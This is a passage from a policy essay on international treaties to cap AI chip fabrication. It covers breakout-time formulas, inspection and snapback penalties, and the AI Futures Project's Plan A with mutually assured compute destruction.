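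Finke recommends postponing the choice of conditions because good ones are hard to write. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and the parties would have to approve them. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

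The model for this is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments committed to research on the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. They agreed on the first binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke's agreement would instead set limits first and the conditions for lifting them later. But, as with a sunset clause, the limits would expire unless the parties extended them. A government that wanted the limits to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. For a cap on fabs, it would be safer to keep the limits in force until the parties approved a condition, though cautious governments would be less willing to sign.

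Scher and colleagues choose this safer default. They suggest lifting the restrictions only after researchers have had years of success at alignment, which means reliably making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would also want strong controls on misuse, a cautious global AI project under international monitoring, and agreement among experts that the alignment methods work for superintelligence. They leave the details open, and governments may want to add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

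Under the draft, the parties would hold a review conference every three years, but amendments would require the consensus of the Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an amendment, whether it weakened the agreement or tightened it.

### A cap that follows breakout time

Instead of choosing a number of wafers, the parties could agree on a minimum breakout time and calculate the cap from it. The formula for fabs, rearranged, gives:

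cap = (dangerous quantity − chips the country could divert) ÷ [good chips per wafer × (required breakout time − retooling delay − production time)]

The cap is in wafers per month, and chips are counted in H100-equivalents. Suppose the dangerous quantity is ten million chips, the country could divert one million from its data centres, and a wafer gives 50 good chips. Other governments need 12 months to detect a breakout and respond, and they want a six-month margin, so the required breakout time is 18 months. With no retooling delay, a production time of four months leaves 14 months, so the cap is 9,000,000 ÷ (50 × 14), or about 12,900 wafers a month.

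If one input changes, the parties have to move the cap to keep the same margin:

| Change | New cap in wafers per month |
|---|---|
| None | 12,900 |
| The dangerous quantity falls to five million | 5,700 |
| The country could divert three million chips | 10,000 |
| A new design doubles the computing power per wafer | 6,400 |
| Other governments need three more months to respond | 10,600 |
| The lines are already full of AI wafers | 10,000 |

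The last row drops the production time from the sum, which is the right assumption for a declared fab that lawfully makes AI chips.

Inspectors could measure some of these inputs, such as how many good chips a wafer gives and how long production takes. The dangerous quantity and the number of chips a country could divert are matters of judgment, the first about AI and the second about how well the monitoring works. To agree on the response time, each government would have to tell its rival how slowly it expected to react to cheating, and few would want to do so honestly.

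Scher and colleagues' draft offers one way to divide the work. Its technical body may change definitions and methods unless the Executive Council vetoes the changes, and the Council may limit chip production. Inspectors could then update the measured inputs, but the United States and China would have to agree on the rest. Both would have reason to argue for a high estimate of the dangerous quantity and a low estimate of the number of divertible chips, since these would raise their own caps.

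The formula could also give the United States a lower cap on its fabs than China because the United States has more AI chips, and the American government might well refuse those terms. If each country could divert 10% of the AI chips it had received by the end of 2025, the United States could divert about 1.4 million and China about 200,000. The American cap would then be about 12,300 wafers a month and the Chinese cap about 14,000.

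If algorithms kept improving, the cap would have to fall even faster than the dangerous quantity of chips, because the number of divertible chips would stay the same. If the dangerous quantity fell by two-thirds each year, the cap would drop from 12,900 wafers a month to 3,300 after one year and 160 after two. Soon after, the country could divert more chips than the dangerous quantity, and even a total ban on production would not restore the margin. The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research on AI algorithms, chip design and chip fabrication. If the restrictions worked, the cap could change much more slowly.

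Negotiators should assume that the two countries will sometimes fail to agree on a new cap. If the old cap remained in force, the margin would shrink while the negotiators argued. The treaty could instead lower the cap by a fixed percentage each year unless both countries voted to stop. This would protect the margin better, but each year's cut would give the countries another reason to leave the treaty.

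### Monitoring and penalties that outlast the cap

Inspections that continue after the cap ends keep detection time short, but they do not lengthen breakout time. The JCPOA would have had this problem after 2031, when its limits on enrichment were due to end but some inspections were to continue.

Monitoring is more useful while a country is still building, because inspectors who track construction sites and tool deliveries could warn other governments years before a new fab reaches full production. A treaty could require the parties to meet whenever one of them began a large fab, to discuss a new limit while the site was still empty. This is a weak duty, since a party could attend the meeting and keep building, but it would give other governments a formal occasion to object to a lawful expansion.

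Earlier treaties suggest that countries may develop weapons in secret once monitoring ends. The Washington Naval Treaty required each navy to report the size of new battleships. After the treaty ended, Japan built the *Yamato* in secret. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles indefinitely, but Scher and colleagues note that it provided for only 13 years of inspections. In 2014, more than a decade after inspections stopped, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Inspectors might have missed it anyway, because they did much of their work at bases and factories that the two governments had declared in the 1980s.

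Penalties can also outlast a cap. Under the JCPOA's "snapback" procedure, UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. A chip treaty could apply a similar rule to lithography machines and spare parts. Deliveries would stop automatically if inspectors reported a breach, and would resume only if the parties voted to allow it.

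Automatic penalties would mainly shorten the response time. If they removed four months of debate, a six-month margin would grow to ten months.

But snapback applies only after a breach, and a fab built after a cap has expired breaks no rule. The parties could solve this by restoring the cap whenever a country's calculated breakout time fell below an agreed minimum. The rule would have to stop tool deliveries well before breakout time reached that minimum. If it applied only once the new lines were running, the country would keep the tools and could restart them in a breakout.

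Some countries may also refuse to accept an automatic penalty, as happened with Iran. In August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to restore the UN sanctions, and nearly all the other members of the Security Council rejected the attempt. When the European governments succeeded in restoring them in 2025, Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions. Snapback would be even harder to enforce against the United States or China, because both could retaliate against the countries that cut off their supplies and no outside body could force them to comply.

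### Growth that a rival can undo

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would let computing power grow enormously but try to make the growth reversible. The United States would build nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. According to Forethought, the chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival government to keep running. If either government caught the other cheating, it could withhold the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

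Each side would also keep a smaller stock of chips beyond its rival's reach. These stocks would reflect the balance before the deal, with 80% held by the United States, 8% by China and 12% by everyone else. By 2040, the United States would have 35% of all other computing power, China 20% and everyone else 45%. If both sides carried out the destruction, China would go from having about half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth as much.

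Scher and colleagues discuss similar measures to deter withdrawal. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that permanently shut them down, or make chips that need several governments' permission to keep working. The two countries could also place important equipment in third countries, which could seize it. Scher and colleagues left these measures out of their draft because they wanted to keep deterrence to a minimum.

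If it worked, the arrangement could restore most of the breakout margin that a large chip stock had removed. Suppose the dangerous quantity is ten million chips, and a country has 50 million within its rival's reach and one million beyond it. Once the rival disables the 50 million, the country must make nine million more. At 10,000 wafers a month, this takes 22 months, so the margin is ten months. At 100,000 wafers a month, it takes about six months, or less than two if the lines were already full of AI wafers. In both cases the margin is negative again.

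For this reason, Forethought argues that the rival would have to destroy the fabs too. Plan A expects a huge robot workforce that could quickly build new fabs, so the rival would have to destroy the robots as well. Forethought estimates that by then this would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

Forethought also doubts that a government could act fast enough. With so much computing power, AI might advance from human level to superintelligence in days. In that time, the cheating government could copy its models and algorithms to another site, send troops to guard its data centres, or secretly disable the switches. If a third power such as Europe also caught up and put some of its data centres near China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

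But Forethought is most concerned that a government might choose not to enforce the deal. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would also discourage enforcement. If China destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's, and China would be left with a tenth of its rival's computing power. If China did nothing, both sides would keep their data centres. Companies and voters would also resist losses on this scale. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against chip export controls, which cost far less.

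The AI Futures Project argues that its choice of locations makes the data centres as easy as possible to destroy. The United States could not defend data centres in Mongolia against China, so if the deal failed, it would destroy them as it left to keep China from taking them. Neither side would need to bomb anything, and both would be left with the stocks they had agreed in advance. The project thinks that if the data centres were farther from the rival, the two sides might fight over them or not bother to destroy them.

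This is a good answer when both governments accept that the deal is over. It is less convincing when one suspects cheating and the other denies it, because the suspicious government would still have to order the destruction and accept its own losses. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thinks humans will more likely than not lose control of AI if the present race continues. A president who believed this might well give the order, but the plan also has to work under successors who may not believe it.

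Forethought suggests that, as the stock of chips grows, highly reliable AI systems should bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. This would prevent hesitation, but it would also remove the last chance to catch a false alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, points out that radar can show whether an enemy has launched its missiles, while experts may disagree about whether a dangerous AI project is under way. It also warns that a government might trigger the destruction for reasons other than a violation, for instance because its economy depended less on AI than its rival's.

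The same critic objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that stage. In the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents resolve a disagreement about a risky new training method by bargaining and threatening each other over the phone. Governments might hesitate to make much of their economies vulnerable to a rival under such loose rules. The AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that even a loosely organised deal would improve on the status quo.

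A cap on fabs would need such a procedure too, since the parties could easily disagree about whether a new building was for phone chips or AI chips. They would also have to agree on how much each side gained. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by letting it catch up, which is what Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

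It may be possible to disable a fab without bombing it. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely switch off its EUV machines in Taiwan. Fabs also need a steady supply of spare parts and specialised chemicals, so suppliers could slow production by withholding them. But relying on these methods would give the countries that host the suppliers much more power over TSMC than over China, which has no EUV machines from ASML and is developing its own equipment. China would probably want similar power over American and Taiwanese fabs before it accepted such a system.

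### Why collapse may matter more than expiry

Two members of the AI Futures Project have given personal estimates of how a hypothetical international agreement to slow AI down might fail. One estimates that it has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening in its first ten years. The other puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the deal at about 20%, and considers breakdown the larger and more neglected risk.

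If the risk is the same every year, 50% over ten years is about 7% a year. The chance that the agreement is still intact when a cap reaches its end date would then be:

| Length of the cap | Chance that the agreement lasts that long |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 71% |
| 10 years | 50% |
| 15 years | 35% |
| 20 years | 25% |
| 30 years | 13% |

On these figures, the agreement would fail or badly weaken before a 15-year cap expired in 65% of cases. Extending the cap to 30 years would make no difference in those cases, but the terms that apply after a breakdown would still matter.

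Several arms agreements failed before any end date could matter. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, both of which had unlimited duration. Russia suspended New START three years before it expired, and the United States left the JCPOA more than seven years before the cap on centrifuges was due to end. START and the Washington Naval Treaty did last until their end dates.

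The collapse of an agreement can also shorten breakout time much more suddenly than the expiry of a cap. When only a cap expires, inspectors still guard the chips in the country's data centres, and the country may need years to build more fabs. If the whole agreement collapses, the country can use those chips at once. Under the earlier cap of 25,000 wafers a month, it could lawfully make the dangerous quantity in only eight months. If it has done so before the collapse, its breakout time is zero, however long the cap had left to run.

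The end date can still affect the chance of a collapse. Governments may start preparing for the agreement to expire, and stop trusting each other, long before it does. Gan's model of the shrinking response window also shows that cheating becomes more tempting as computing power grows. A later date might therefore make the agreement somewhat more durable.

Treaty terms meant for a collapse of the agreement differ in how much they require governments to do during the crisis. A switch or a snapback clause works only if someone is willing to use it, or at least to let it operate. A low limit on fabs and chip stocks requires no such decision, because the country already lacks the extra chips. This is a reason for a cap on chipmaking to keep both small from the start, even at a high commercial cost, instead of letting them grow and relying on a rival to destroy them.
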